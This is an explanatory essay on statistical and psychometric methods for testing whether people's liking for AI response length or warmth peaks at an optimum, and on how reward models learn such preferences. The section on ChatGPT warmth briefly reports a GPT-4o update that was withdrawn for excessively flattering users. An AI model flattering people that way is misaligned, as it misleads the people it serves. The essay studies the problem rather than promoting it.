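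The weakness of a just-about-right scale is that it presupposes an optimum. Reading "too long" among the options may make someone find a response long, even if length would never have affected their choice. Some attributes also sound good or bad, which can bias the answers. People tend to say that a dessert has too little chocolate almost regardless of how much it has, and few will tell a researcher that they would like more flattery. The scale is therefore better for locating an optimum than for establishing that one exists. It can still provide evidence for a monotone model, because if hardly anyone says "too long" even at 800 words, there is little sign that preference declines with length up to that point.

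People ask for changes, such as "make this shorter", in ordinary use, so these requests take no extra effort to collect and aren't influenced by a leading question. A series of requests can give upper and lower bounds on a person's ideal. If someone asks for a shorter version of a 600-word response, gets 150 words and then asks for a little more, their ideal length is probably between 150 and 600 words. But only people who are dissatisfied enough to type a request make one, and those who don't may be satisfied or indifferent, or may have given up.

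### Warmth in ChatGPT

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT produced signed evidence of this kind about warmth. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. A few months later GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025), users complained that the new model was less conversational and friendly, and OpenAI promised to make it warmer. On 19 December 2025 the company announced settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each with the options More, Default and Less.

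Each choice of More or Less shows whether a person's ideal is above or below the default. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that OpenAI says the settings change tone and style but not capabilities. If so, they come closer to holding content constant than most preference data do.

The complaints alone are weak evidence that warmth has an optimum, although it is plausible that the flattering update overshot one and GPT-5 fell short of it. Flattery and warmth are different attributes, as a friend can be warm and still tell you that your plan is bad. A person who wants as much friendliness as possible and no flattery would have complained both times, even though their liking is monotone in both attributes. Different people may also have complained each time, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than tone.

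Counting how many people choose More and Less would help, but the counts would need careful interpretation. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, writes that most people have never opened these settings, so Default covers both people who are happy with the tone and people who don't know they can change it. An experiment would be more convincing. OpenAI could give random groups of users different default levels of warmth and count the requests for More and Less in each group. If liking is single-peaked, requests for More should outnumber requests for Less at the cold end, and the reverse should hold at the warm end. If people simply want more warmth, requests for More should outnumber requests for Less at every level.

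### Tests for a peak

The simplest check is to group suitable comparisons by midpoint, separately for each prompt, and compute how often the longer response wins in each group. In the running example, this share falls from 82% to 18%. To indicate an optimum, the share must be clearly above half at low midpoints and clearly below half at high ones. A fall from 82% to 55% shows only that extra length is worth less and less. With 50 judgements in a group, the 95% confidence interval is about 14 percentage points either way, so the groups can't be very small.

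The win rate of each length can be a misleading guide to the optimum, because it depends on which lengths it was compared with. Suppose people tend to prefer longer responses, but the 200-word ones were compared only with 50-word ones and won 80% of the time, while the 800-word ones were compared only with 400-word ones and won 60%. The win rate then falls between 200 and 800 words even though liking rises with length. If every length is compared with every other equally often, win rates are safe to compare across lengths. In the running example, the five lengths from 50 to 800 words would then win 25%, 63%, 75%, 63% and 25% of their comparisons.

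Pooling data across prompts can also create or hide a peak. Because prompts that call for long responses tend to get them, most of the long responses in a pooled dataset answer such prompts.

The developer next fits a quadratic score, with weight *a* on *x* and *b* on *x*². If *b* is negative, the developer checks that the turning point, −*a*/(2*b*), lies within the range of the data. For comparisons, this means the range of the pairs' midpoints rather than of the response lengths, because each pair measures the slope of a quadratic score at its midpoint. For example, if the data include only the pairs up to 200 words, the highest midpoint is 141 words, so the fitted ideal of 200 words is an extrapolation.

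A fitted quadratic can have a highly significant *b* and a turning point inside the data even when liking has no peak. A significant squared term shows only that the curve bends, and a curve can bend without turning down. Suppose responses with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words are rated 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that each doubling adds a point and liking rises throughout. The quadratic in words that best fits these ratings still peaks at about 710 words. It predicts a rating of 2.0 for a 1,200-word response, while the true pattern would give 4.6. If the developer measures length in doublings instead, the ratings lie on a straight line, so the squared term is zero and the peak disappears.

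Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains where such false peaks come from. A quadratic that rises steeply and then flattens must come down further along, whatever the data there look like. In a published study that Simonsohn uses as an example, 188 workers rated their AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. The squared term was significant, and the study concluded that moderate use goes with the most creativity. But 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on usage, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn dropped the workers who scored below 2, the downturn at high usage disappeared, although every high-usage worker was still in the data. Word counts often show a similar pattern, with many short responses, a few very long ones and the largest gains at the short end.

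A stricter test comes from Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*. For a peak, the slope must be positive at the low end of the data and negative at the high end:

$$a + 2b\,x_{\text{low}} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a + 2b\,x_{\text{high}} < 0.$$

The developer runs a one-sided test of each inequality and accepts a peak only if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely within the range of the data. In large samples, the test also works for logistic regression and therefore for the Bradley-Terry model. For that model, the lowest and highest midpoints should serve as the two ends of the range.

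Lind and Mehlum illustrate the difference with 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. Both coefficients of the quadratic were clearly significant, with absolute *t*-values of 2.77 and 2.89. The downward slope at the high end had a *t*-value of only 1.85 (*p* = 0.03), so the evidence for a peak was significant but weaker than the evidence for either coefficient. They also reviewed seven articles in the *American Economic Review* that had used regressions to look for such shapes. None had used their test, but they thought most work of this kind was fairly reliable because researchers usually checked that the turning point was inside the data.

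*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) is much more critical of the Lind-Mehlum test, which is valid only if the true curve is quadratic. In Simonsohn's simulations, the test often found peaks in curves that only rise, with a false-positive rate that reached 100% under realistic conditions. In the ratings above, for example, the fitted quadratic has a slope of −0.15 points per 100 words at 800 words, although the true slope there is positive. With enough data, that negative slope will be statistically significant.

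Simonsohn's two-lines test replaces the quadratic with two straight lines, one fitted below a breakpoint and the other above it. It indicates a peak only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. The test works even though real liking doesn't follow two straight lines, because each line only estimates the average slope on its side. For the same reason, the lines must be allowed a gap at the breakpoint. Forcing them to meet can produce many false positives.

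To choose the breakpoint, *twolines*, an R implementation of the two-lines test, first fits a smooth curve and finds its most extreme interior value. It then applies what Simonsohn calls the Robin Hood procedure, which moves the breakpoint to strengthen the line with weaker evidence at the expense of the other. After publication on the blog, a reader, Yair Heller, found a case with about 20% false positives, in which the noise was greater on one side than on the other. Simonsohn now recommends standard errors that allow for unequal noise. When applied to the study of AI use and creativity, the test gave *p* = 0.81, so there was no evidence of a downturn.

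The published test is for ratings, but it is easy to construct a version for comparisons. The developer splits the pairs by midpoint and fits a separate length slope on each side with the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. If longer were always better, people would favour the longer response even in pairs above the split, so a curve that only flattens cannot produce a negative slope there. With 100 judgements of each of the four neighbouring pairs in the running example, the longer response would win 72% of 200 comparisons below the split and 28% of 200 above it, each about six standard errors from 50%. To keep the test valid, the developer can choose the split on one half of the data and test on the other. The standard errors should also account for repeated people and prompts.

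The two-lines test has less power because it assumes less, especially when few pairs lie beyond the peak. A failed test is therefore not evidence that liking is monotone. If the confidence interval for the longer response's win rate at the highest midpoints runs from 44% to 58%, the sensible next step is to collect pairs with still higher midpoints.

### What people choose

All of these tests find the peak of whatever the judgements measure. Three optima are easy to confuse: the level people choose, the level that serves them best (for instance, by helping them learn something or notice a mistake), and the level at which a response is most likely to be correct. A student might choose a 600-word explanation but learn most from a 200-word one, while the version with the fewest errors has 60 words. A reward model trained on comparisons learns the level people choose, even if the developer wanted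 one of the others.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of linear and quadratic scores for choice data in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person in four datasets, first with a linear score and then with a squared term added for every attribute. They evaluated each model by its average penalty on held-out comparisons, so lower is better.

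| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Attributes | Penalty, linear | Penalty, quadratic | People for whom quadratic was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 5 | 0.285 | 0.263 | 56 of 77 |
| Food donation | 45 | 7 | 0.447 | 0.542 | 3 of 19 |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 20 | 1.005 | 2.024 | 1 of 200 |
| AI responses | 57 | 15 | 0.512 | 0.544 | 1,079 of 2,387 |

The quadratic score had the lower penalty only for kidney allocation. In that dataset, people sometimes saw the same question twice and answered differently 6.9% of the time, so no model of an individual could predict more than 93.1% of the answers to repeated questions. The linear model predicted 89.9% of those answers correctly and the quadratic model 92.5%, which is close to that limit.

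Much of this pattern probably comes from the amount of data per person, so it is weaker evidence for monotone models than it first appears. Adding a squared term for every attribute doubles the number of weights. The quadratic model had 48 comparisons per weight for kidney allocation, about three for food donation, and fewer than two for the other datasets. In the datasets with few comparisons per weight, the extra weights mostly fit noise, as Wojtowicz and colleagues say. The trolley problems are uninformative in any case, because even the linear model had a penalty above 0.693, which is what a model would get by giving every option a 50% chance.

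For AI responses, the quadratic model predicted more choices correctly (77.3% against 74.5%) but had a worse penalty, which suggests that it was overconfident. The 15 attributes in this test come from a language model's representation of the text, which is already a nonlinear function of the text, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test response length on its own. The better fit for kidney allocation does not imply a peak. For example, each extra year of life that a patient is expected to gain may count for less than the one before.

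Their second result supports linear models more clearly. If the quadratic scores are correct, making decisions with linear scores instead loses only 1.1% of the achievable welfare for kidney allocation and at most 4.0% for any dataset. Using the wrong curve therefore loses little welfare when the options are ones that people already faced. It could lose much more in reinforcement learning, which creates new options at whatever lengths receive the highest reward.

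These numbers overstate the difficulty for a developer who suspects that one particular attribute has an optimum. Testing this for length, with comparisons pooled across many people, adds one weight to a model fitted to thousands of observations. Overfitting becomes a problem again when the developer wants to estimate each person's ideal point separately from a few dozen comparisons.

In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, AI judges rated longer answers higher. On the 620 single questions, each doubling of length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher and a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. The analysis compared answers to the same question by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated conversations with patients, each doubling was associated with a rank between 1.66 and 3.00 places better, depending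 on how many turns the judges saw.

This is a strong association, but it is little help in determining whether scores peak at some length. Ansari and colleagues fitted a single slope per doubling of length, which would be positive even with a peak if most answers were shorter than the judges' ideal. They also didn't vary length experimentally, and completeness was one of the five scoring criteria, so longer answers may have deserved some of their extra points for being more complete. The physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete.

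Some evidence suggests that AI judges reward length for its own sake. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long responses still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. If that is typical, a developer who replaces people with AI judges may collect comparisons that show no downturn in preference as responses get longer, even where people's liking does fall. It would be worth having people and AI judges compare the same pairs.

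### What serves people, and what is correct

The best-known evidence for a middle optimum concerns usefulness. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 participants 15 reasoning problems, each with an explanation and a conclusion written by GPT-5. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed only the final conclusion. Participants judged whether each response was correct, and the researchers then divided the responses into thirds by length.

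| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted error | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals. Participants caught errors in medium-length responses about twice as often as in short ones, possibly because short responses contain too little reasoning to expose a wrong conclusion. Long responses may be tiring to check.

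The intervals are wide, and the one for medium responses overlaps both of the others. A rough calculation from them, treating the three estimates as independent, puts the rise from short to medium at 2.3 standard errors and the fall from medium to long at 1.8. That would just pass a one-sided test on each side, and Friedman and colleagues had predicted the pattern. But with seven faulty responses, each length group had only two or three on average, so one unusually obvious error in the medium group could account for much of the difference. The lengths were those that GPT-5 had produced, so length also varied with the problem. All the responses had between 42 and 150 words, with a median of 70. Even the long ones would be short for many uses of AI, and a developer can't infer from the result whether 300 words would be better or worse than 150.

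In a note-taking experiment described by Friedman and colleagues, Xinyue Chen and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between what people prefer and what benefits them. People preferred higher levels of AI assistance because these took less effort, but they did better on a later test after an intermediate level. If this holds more widely, comparisons would suggest a monotone reward for assistance even though learning peaks at an intermediate level.

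Tutoring data provide similar evidence about length. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding even after controlling for length, so the extra words seem to have done harm only when they added nothing concrete. However, the researchers didn't set the lengths. A tutor may write more because a student is struggling, and that alone would make long responses look harmful.

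Correctness can depend on length for a purely arithmetical reason. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a five-sentence response is free of errors 90% of the time and a forty-sentence one only 45% of the time. By this measure the shortest response is always best. Once omissions count as errors, as they should if a response about a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction, very short responses suffer too and an intermediate optimum becomes possible. (The effect of how long a model reasons before it answers is a separate matter.)

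In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected choices and correctness ratings from the same people. Over 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of responses from 13 language models and also rated responses on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The responses they chose tended to be longer than the ones they rejected. Yet they recorded an accuracy failure in 50% of their ratings for longer responses, against 24% for shorter ones. The figures for harmlessness were almost the same.

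Other results from the same study make it doubtful that clinicians choose length at the expense of accuracy. In the comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians chose the response they rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time. In another 37% they rated the two equally accurate, so something other than rated accuracy decided the choice. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, but completeness is itself important in medicine. The high failure rate of long responses may also reflect harder cases, since failures were more common for long case descriptions too and the models did not all receive the same tasks.

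Ties in accuracy matter most for a reward model. When a clinician judges two responses equally accurate, even a mild preference for length can decide the comparison, and over thousands of such ties the reward model will learn that preference. A developer can check whether this matters by collecting correctness ratings for the same rewritten responses that people compare, then plotting both the ratings and the choices against length. For example, choices might peak at 400 words while errors rise steadily from 150, and a curve fitted to the choices alone would not show that conflict.

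## Unfolding models from psychometrics

A developer who finds that liking falls once an attribute passes some level still needs a formula for the curve. Psychometricians developed such formulas mainly to analyse questionnaires, but several can be applied to response length with little change.

*Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) analyses a survey in which 2,621 people rated ten statements about US immigration policy from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay legally, but only if they meet requirements such as learning English and paying a significant fine. People who oppose any legal status disagree with it, and people who want legal status without conditions may disagree too, so agreement should be highest somewhere in the middle of the political scale. Another statement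 was that all undocumented immigrants should be required to return home, and agreement with that one should rise from left to right.

The usual dominance model for a yes-or-no answer is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta-\delta)\big),$$

where θ is the person's position, δ is the statement's position and α sets how steeply agreement rises. With α = 1 and δ = 0, 5% of people at −3 agree, 50% of people at 0 and 95% of people at 3. No choice of α and δ makes agreement fall at both ends. If people at the two ends are equally likely to reject a statement, the best α is about zero, and the statement looks as if it had nothing to do with politics. (A linear length score fails in the same way when the pairs lie evenly around the ideal length.)

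### Folding the line

In Coombs's unfolding model, folding the scale at a person's ideal point and reading outwards from the fold gives that person's order of preference. Suppose people rank responses of 50, 200, 400 and 800 words to the same prompt.

Two responses swap places in the ranking when the ideal crosses their midpoint. Four responses have six midpoints, which cut the scale into seven stretches, so only seven of the 24 possible rankings fit any ideal at all. If people perceive length in doublings, these are the seven:

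| Ideal length (words) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | 50, 200, 400, 800 |
| 100 to 141 | 200, 50, 400, 800 |
| 141 to 200 | 200, 400, 50, 800 |
| 200 to 283 | 200, 400, 800, 50 |
| 283 to 400 | 400, 200, 800, 50 |
| 400 to 566 | 400, 800, 200, 50 |
| Above 566 | 800, 400, 200, 50 |

The researcher works backward from the rankings to the scale. The first and last rankings are mirror images and give the order of the responses. The fourth depends on their spacing. Someone can rank the responses 200, 400, 800, 50 only if the distance from 50 to 200 is greater than the distance from 400 to 800. That is true if length is measured in doublings (two against one) but false if it is measured in words (150 against 400). If people perceived length in words, the fourth ranking would be 400, 200, 50, 800, and the other six would stay the same.

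Rankings of four well-chosen responses can show which measure of length matches people's perception. It helps to know this before testing for an optimum, since the wrong measure can create a false peak.

Coombs's model doesn't allow for error, though. Brown (2016) points out in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* that it predicts a person will always choose the nearer option. People misjudge lengths and change their minds, so some of their rankings will fit no ideal point.

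### The GGUM

*A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses* (Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin, 2000) introduced the generalized graded unfolding model (GGUM), now the most widely used unfolding model. The GGUM gives the probability of each possible response and handles both yes-or-no and graded answers.

The main idea is that a person can disagree for two reasons. Someone whose own position is below the statement's disagrees "from below", and someone above it disagrees "from above". The questionnaire records only "disagree", so the reason stays hidden. Agreement has the same two hidden versions, because a person who agrees may still be slightly below or slightly above the statement. A yes-or-no question therefore has four hidden answers, which run in order along the scale:

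1. disagree from below
2. agree from below
3. agree from above
4. disagree from above.

As a person's position rises, the most likely hidden answer moves from the first to the fourth. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* notes that these hidden answers follow an ordinary dominance model, the generalized partial credit model. The peak appears only when the GGUM adds the probabilities of hidden answers that look the same to the researcher.

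Besides θ and δ, the model has a discrimination parameter α, which sets how sharply answers depend on distance, and thresholds τ, which give the positions, relative to δ, of the boundaries between neighbouring hidden answers. If τ₁ = −2, a person two units below the statement is equally likely to disagree from below and to agree from below. The GGUM has a mirror-image boundary two units above the statement.

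For answers graded from 0 (strongest disagreement) to *K* (strongest agreement), the full formula is

$$P(Y=k\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\alpha\left[k(\theta-\delta)-T_k\right]}+e^{\alpha\left[(M-k)(\theta-\delta)-T_k\right]}}{\sum_{w=0}^{K}\left(e^{\alpha\left[w(\theta-\delta)-T_w\right]}+e^{\alpha\left[(M-w)(\theta-\delta)-T_w\right]}\right)},$$

with *M* = 2*K* + 1, *T<sub>k</sub>* = τ₀ + τ₁ + … + τ<sub>k</sub> and τ₀ = 0. In the numerator, the first term is the version of answer *k* from below and the second is the version from above. The denominator adds up both versions of every answer, so the probabilities sum to 1.

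For a yes-or-no question (*K* = 1, *M* = 3) with α = 1, δ = 0 and τ₁ = −2, the four hidden answers of a person at θ = 3 have weights of 1, e⁵ = 148, e⁸ = 2,981 and e⁹ = 8,103. The two agreeing answers account for 3,129 of the total weight of 11,233, so the person agrees with probability 0.28. The table gives the same calculation for three positions.

| Hidden answer | θ = −3 | θ = 0 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
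| Disagree from below | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Agree from below | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Agree from above | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Disagree from above | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| **Agree (both kinds)** | **0.28** | **0.88** | **0.28** |

Even a person exactly at the statement's position agrees only 88% of the time. In the yes-or-no case, the peak's height is σ(−ατ₁), so moving the threshold closer to zero makes the curve lower and narrower. With τ₁ = −0.5, for example, the peak is 0.62.

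### The same curve for response length

To apply the GGUM to length, let δ be a response's length, θ a user's ideal length, and "agree" mean "this response is the right length". Both lengths are on a log scale where one unit is a doubling. If α stays at 1 and τ₁ at −2, 88% of users whose ideal is 200 words agree that a 200-word response is the right length, as do 78% of those whose ideal is 100 or 400 words and 28% of those whose ideal is 25 or 1,600 words.

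θ and δ enter the formula only through their difference, θ − δ. If α and τ are the same for all responses, one curve therefore describes both how different users judge one response and how one user judges responses of different lengths. In general, a peak in agreement need not be a peak in preference, but here the two coincide because the statement is about how well a response fits the user's own ideal.

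A developer who asks a just-about-right question doesn't need the GGUM, because "too short" and "too long" show which way a user disagrees. The three answers are in order along the scale, so an ordinary dominance model for ordered answers can handle them. The GGUM is more useful for judgements such as a thumbs-down, which don't record the reason. But a thumbs-down can also mean that the response is wrong or rude, and the GGUM has no hidden answer for either.

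The yes-or-no GGUM also yields a score that a reward model could use. Its log-odds of agreement simplify to

$$r = -\alpha\tau_1+\ln\frac{\cosh\left(\alpha(\theta-\delta)/2\right)}{\cosh\left(3\alpha(\theta-\delta)/2\right)}.$$

Near the ideal, this behaves like a quadratic reward. Further out, it falls by about α for every extra unit of distance, while the quadratic reward falls faster and faster. The two therefore assign quite different rewards to responses that are far too long.

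### Models for choices between two options

Some questionnaires ask people to choose between statements instead of rating each one. Brown compares models for such data on three features: how many options people see at once, how each option's appeal depends on the person's position, and how the appeals determine the choice. Bradley-Terry specifies only the third feature, so a researcher can combine it with either rising or single-peaked appeal.

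Brown considers four theories of choice: Thurstone's, Coombs's, Bradley-Terry-Luce, and Andrich's. In probabilistic form they reduce to two formulas, one based on the normal distribution and one on the logistic function. When all the options are equally noisy, the probabilities from the two formulas differ by at most 0.02. The assumption about appeal matters far more than the choice of formula.

David Andrich's theory connects ratings to choices. Suppose a person silently accepts or rejects each of two responses. If they accept only one, they choose it. If they accept both or neither, they reconsider until exactly one is acceptable. With *P<sub>i</sub>* as the probability of accepting response *i*, the chance of choosing *i* over *j* is

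$$\frac{P_i(1-P_j)}{P_i(1-P_j)+(1-P_i)P_j}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad r=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the log-odds of acceptance as the score. In 2005, Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow put the GGUM's acceptance probabilities into this formula to model pairs of personality statements.

Joseph Zinnes and Richard Griggs took another route in 1974. They kept Coombs's rule that people choose the nearer option but let people perceive the options and their own ideal with random error. A person chooses option *i* over option *k* if it seems nearer, which happens when

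$$(\delta_i-\delta_k)(2\theta-\delta_i-\delta_k)>0,$$

with perceived values in place of the true ones. For two lengths, the first factor is positive if *i* seems longer, and the second is positive if the ideal seems to be above the midpoint. The person chooses *i* if both factors are positive or both are negative. With normal errors of equal size, the two factors are independent, and the probability is

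$$P=\Phi(a)\Phi(b)+\big(1-\Phi(a)\big)\big(1-\Phi(b)\big),\qquad a=\frac{2\theta-\delta_i-\delta_k}{\sqrt3},\quad b=\delta_i-\delta_k.$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the unit of length is the standard deviation of the error in comparing two options.

The next table shows how often the longer response wins when the ideal is 200 words. The quadratic reward has γ = 0.5 as before, the GGUM score has α = 1, and the Zinnes-Griggs model has an error of one doubling. The last column uses Bradley-Terry with a score that falls by 1 per doubling away from the ideal.

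| Pair (words) | Quadratic reward | GGUM score | Zinnes-Griggs | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 against 400 | 38% | 32% | 35% | 27% |
| 400 against 800 | 18% | 24% | 19% | 27% |
| 1,600 against 3,200 | 3% | 26% | 16% | 27% |

All four models predict that most people will pick the shorter response in every pair, and telling them apart on the first two rows would take a lot of data. In the third row, the quadratic reward predicts that almost everyone will prefer 1,600 words to 3,200, while the GGUM and absolute distance predict that about a quarter will still pick the longer response. In the Zinnes-Griggs model, that share can't fall below 16% for pairs one doubling apart, because that is how often people in the model misjudge which response is longer. Such misjudgements seem unlikely for a 1,600-word gap but are easy to imagine for two levels of warmth.

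Brown reports that the psychometrician Yoshio Takane preferred squared distance to absolute distance, partly because it fitted real data slightly better. A developer can check which distance better fits preferences about response length by including some pairs in which both responses are far too long, since ordinary preference data may contain few of these.

### When choices cannot reveal the peak

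Brown also derives a result that seems to threaten the whole exercise. Suppose an option's appeal is −½(θ − δ)². The difference in appeal between options *i* and *k* is then

$$(\delta_i-\delta_k)\,\theta-\tfrac12(\delta_i^2-\delta_k^2).$$

The squared term in θ cancels, so for any given pair this expression is linear in the person's position. A linear model that gives each option its own slope λ and intercept μ makes exactly the same predictions when λ = δ and μ = −½δ². Choices between statements about a single trait therefore can't show whether people's liking peaks, provided all the statements measure the trait equally well.

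The result matters less to a developer who studies length. The linear model can imitate the ideal-point model only because its intercepts supply the squared term. A psychologist has to estimate λ and μ for every statement from the choices alone, with nothing to check the estimates against, but a developer can measure length by counting words. If the intercepts for responses of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words follow the curve −½δ², the supposedly linear model's reward has a peak. A linear reward without such intercepts makes different predictions, and pairs with midpoints on both sides of the ideal can refute it.

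For attributes that can't be counted, such as warmth, an ideal-point model may fit no better than a linear one if the developer infers each response's level of the attribute only from which responses people choose. Separate ratings of that level, collected from other people, would help to distinguish between the two models.

A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise results, but in Brown's analysis, results that share a response also share its random error. Treating the six as independent judgements makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

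### The dispute over personality tests

In personality testing, the choice between the two kinds of model is controversial. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 years After Likert*, argue that people answer personality statements by judging how close each statement is to them. Brown's example of a statement that clearly works this way is "My attention to detail is about average", which very careful and very careless people should both reject. The disagreement is mainly about ordinary statements such as "I keep my paperwork in order".

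The most direct evidence for ideal points came from comparisons of fit. *Item Responding in Personality Assessment* (Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2006) fitted two ideal-point models and two dominance models to data from a widely used personality questionnaire. The ideal-point models fitted as well or better. Stark and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of ideal-point models, which can fit a rising curve but don't require one.

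The same flexibility makes good fit weak evidence that people actually answer by closeness. Alzarouni and De Ayala, in *Assessing Model Fit of the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model*, simulated answers from known models and checked which model a standard criterion (AIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters) would select. When the answers came from the GGUM, AIC always selected the GGUM. When they came from a dominance model, the result depended on the number of yes-or-no questions:

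| Questions | AIC wrongly selected the GGUM, 500 people | AIC wrongly selected the GGUM, 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 99% |
| 20 | 1% | 5% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

With ten questions, AIC chose the wrong model more often as the number of respondents grew. With four answer categories instead of two, it still chose the wrong model about 30% of the time for ten questions, but almost never for 20 or more. A popular test of absolute fit did much worse. With its conventional cut-off, it rarely flagged the GGUM as unsuitable for yes-or-no dominance data.

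The GGUM can approximate a rising curve by placing its peak where there are hardly any people. Alzarouni and De Ayala give an example in which the true dominance curve is centred at 0 and the fitted GGUM peaks at 2.85. With their parameters (α = 1.45 and τ₁ = −2.8 for the GGUM, a slope of 1.5 for the dominance curve), the probability of agreement at θ = 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0.49, 0.81, 0.96 and 0.98 under the GGUM and 0.50, 0.82, 0.95 and 0.99 under the dominance model. At θ = 6, it is 0.38 under the GGUM and almost exactly 1 under the dominance model. But if positions follow a standard normal distribution, only about one person in 740 is above 3, so there is little data to distinguish the models. The same difficulty arises when the ideal response length is beyond all the lengths in a dataset.

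*Can the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model Fit Dominance Responses?* (December 2025) examines the question for graded answers. It describes the GGUM as more flexible in theory than the generalized partial credit model, a dominance model, and reports that fitting the GGUM to answers generated by the dominance model can produce overlapping item response curves. An acceptable GGUM fit alone therefore does not support a peak in agreement. To support one, the peak has to lie at trait levels where there are respondents, and agreement has to fall beyond it.

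*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, which favours ideal-point models, reports that Stark and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 between ideal-point and monotone scores across all 2,000 people. Among the 100 people with the highest ideal-point scores, the correlation for some traits was about −0.40. Selecting a narrow group weakens a correlation, but it would still be close to 0.9 in the top 5% if the scores had a joint normal distribution. The two models therefore produce different rankings of people at the extreme, which matters to an employer who hires from the top of the list, but the correlation doesn't show which ranking is correct.

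The same review describes research on whether people can be too conscientious for their jobs. Just under half of earlier studies, all of which used dominance scoring, had found that performance rises and then falls with conscientiousness. When Carter and colleagues reanalysed company data in 2014, ideal-point scoring detected a curved relationship in every comparison, while two kinds of dominance scoring detected one in 37.5% and 75% of comparisons. Dominance scoring may therefore have hidden the downturn.

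A 2017 simulation by Carter and colleagues makes that conclusion less certain. They applied ideal-point scoring to answers generated by a dominance model and found significant curvature where none existed. These false curves bent upwards, so they don't directly explain the downturns in the company data, but they show that a method can detect more curves without measuring better. Later simulations suggest that the problem shrinks with samples of around 2,000 people, and at least one comparison on real data found no practical difference between the methods.

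Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares were among the critics who replied to Drasgow and colleagues in the same journal issue, and one of their concerns was writing questionnaire statements. *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT With Dominance Items* develops this objection, arguing that statements from the middle of a scale are harder to write and answer, and easily become vague or combine two claims in one sentence. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* adds that dominance models are simpler and easier to estimate and generally work well for personality, while ideal-point models are useful for political and social attitudes.

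In their rejoinder, *Improving the Measurement of Psychological Variables*, Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark insist that correctly modelling how people answer is critical, for instance in adaptive testing and in working out how many separate traits a questionnaire measures. In *Constructing Personality Scales under the Assumptions of an Ideal Point*, Chernyshenko, Stark and colleagues built scales of orderliness with both ideal-point and dominance approaches. The ideal-point approach offered more flexibility for creating new scales and did not harm the validity of the scores. These results support permitting ideal-point scales but give little reason to replace dominance scales that already work.

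Part of the disagreement may come from differences between people. The 2018 review cites a study in which an ideal-point model generally fitted individuals' answers better, and people with high verbal ability or conscientiousness were more likely to answer by how close a statement was to their own position. Job applicants, by contrast, may treat each statement as a minimum standard to meet. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) therefore uses a mixture model, which lets some groups follow a dominance model and others an unfolding model. It finds that personality scores also predict certain outcomes better in some groups than in others.

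The case for unfolding models is much stronger where questionnaires do contain statements from the middle. Lei and Rodriguez compared a dominance model, the GGUM and their own new unfolding model on the immigration survey, using a criterion that penalises complexity and on which higher values are better.

| Model | Score | People with more than one peak in their estimated position |
|---|---|---|
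| Dominance model | −38,532 | not reported |
| GGUM | −34,715 | 61% |
| Lei and Rodriguez's model | −34,295 | 8.1% |

The dominance model's ranking of people appeared unrelated to the party they supported, while both unfolding models largely separated Democrats from Republicans. This is good evidence that a dominance model can fail badly. But the survey's designers wrote most of the statements so that people at both extremes would reject them. The result is therefore weak evidence about typical personality questionnaires.

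### What unfolding models cost

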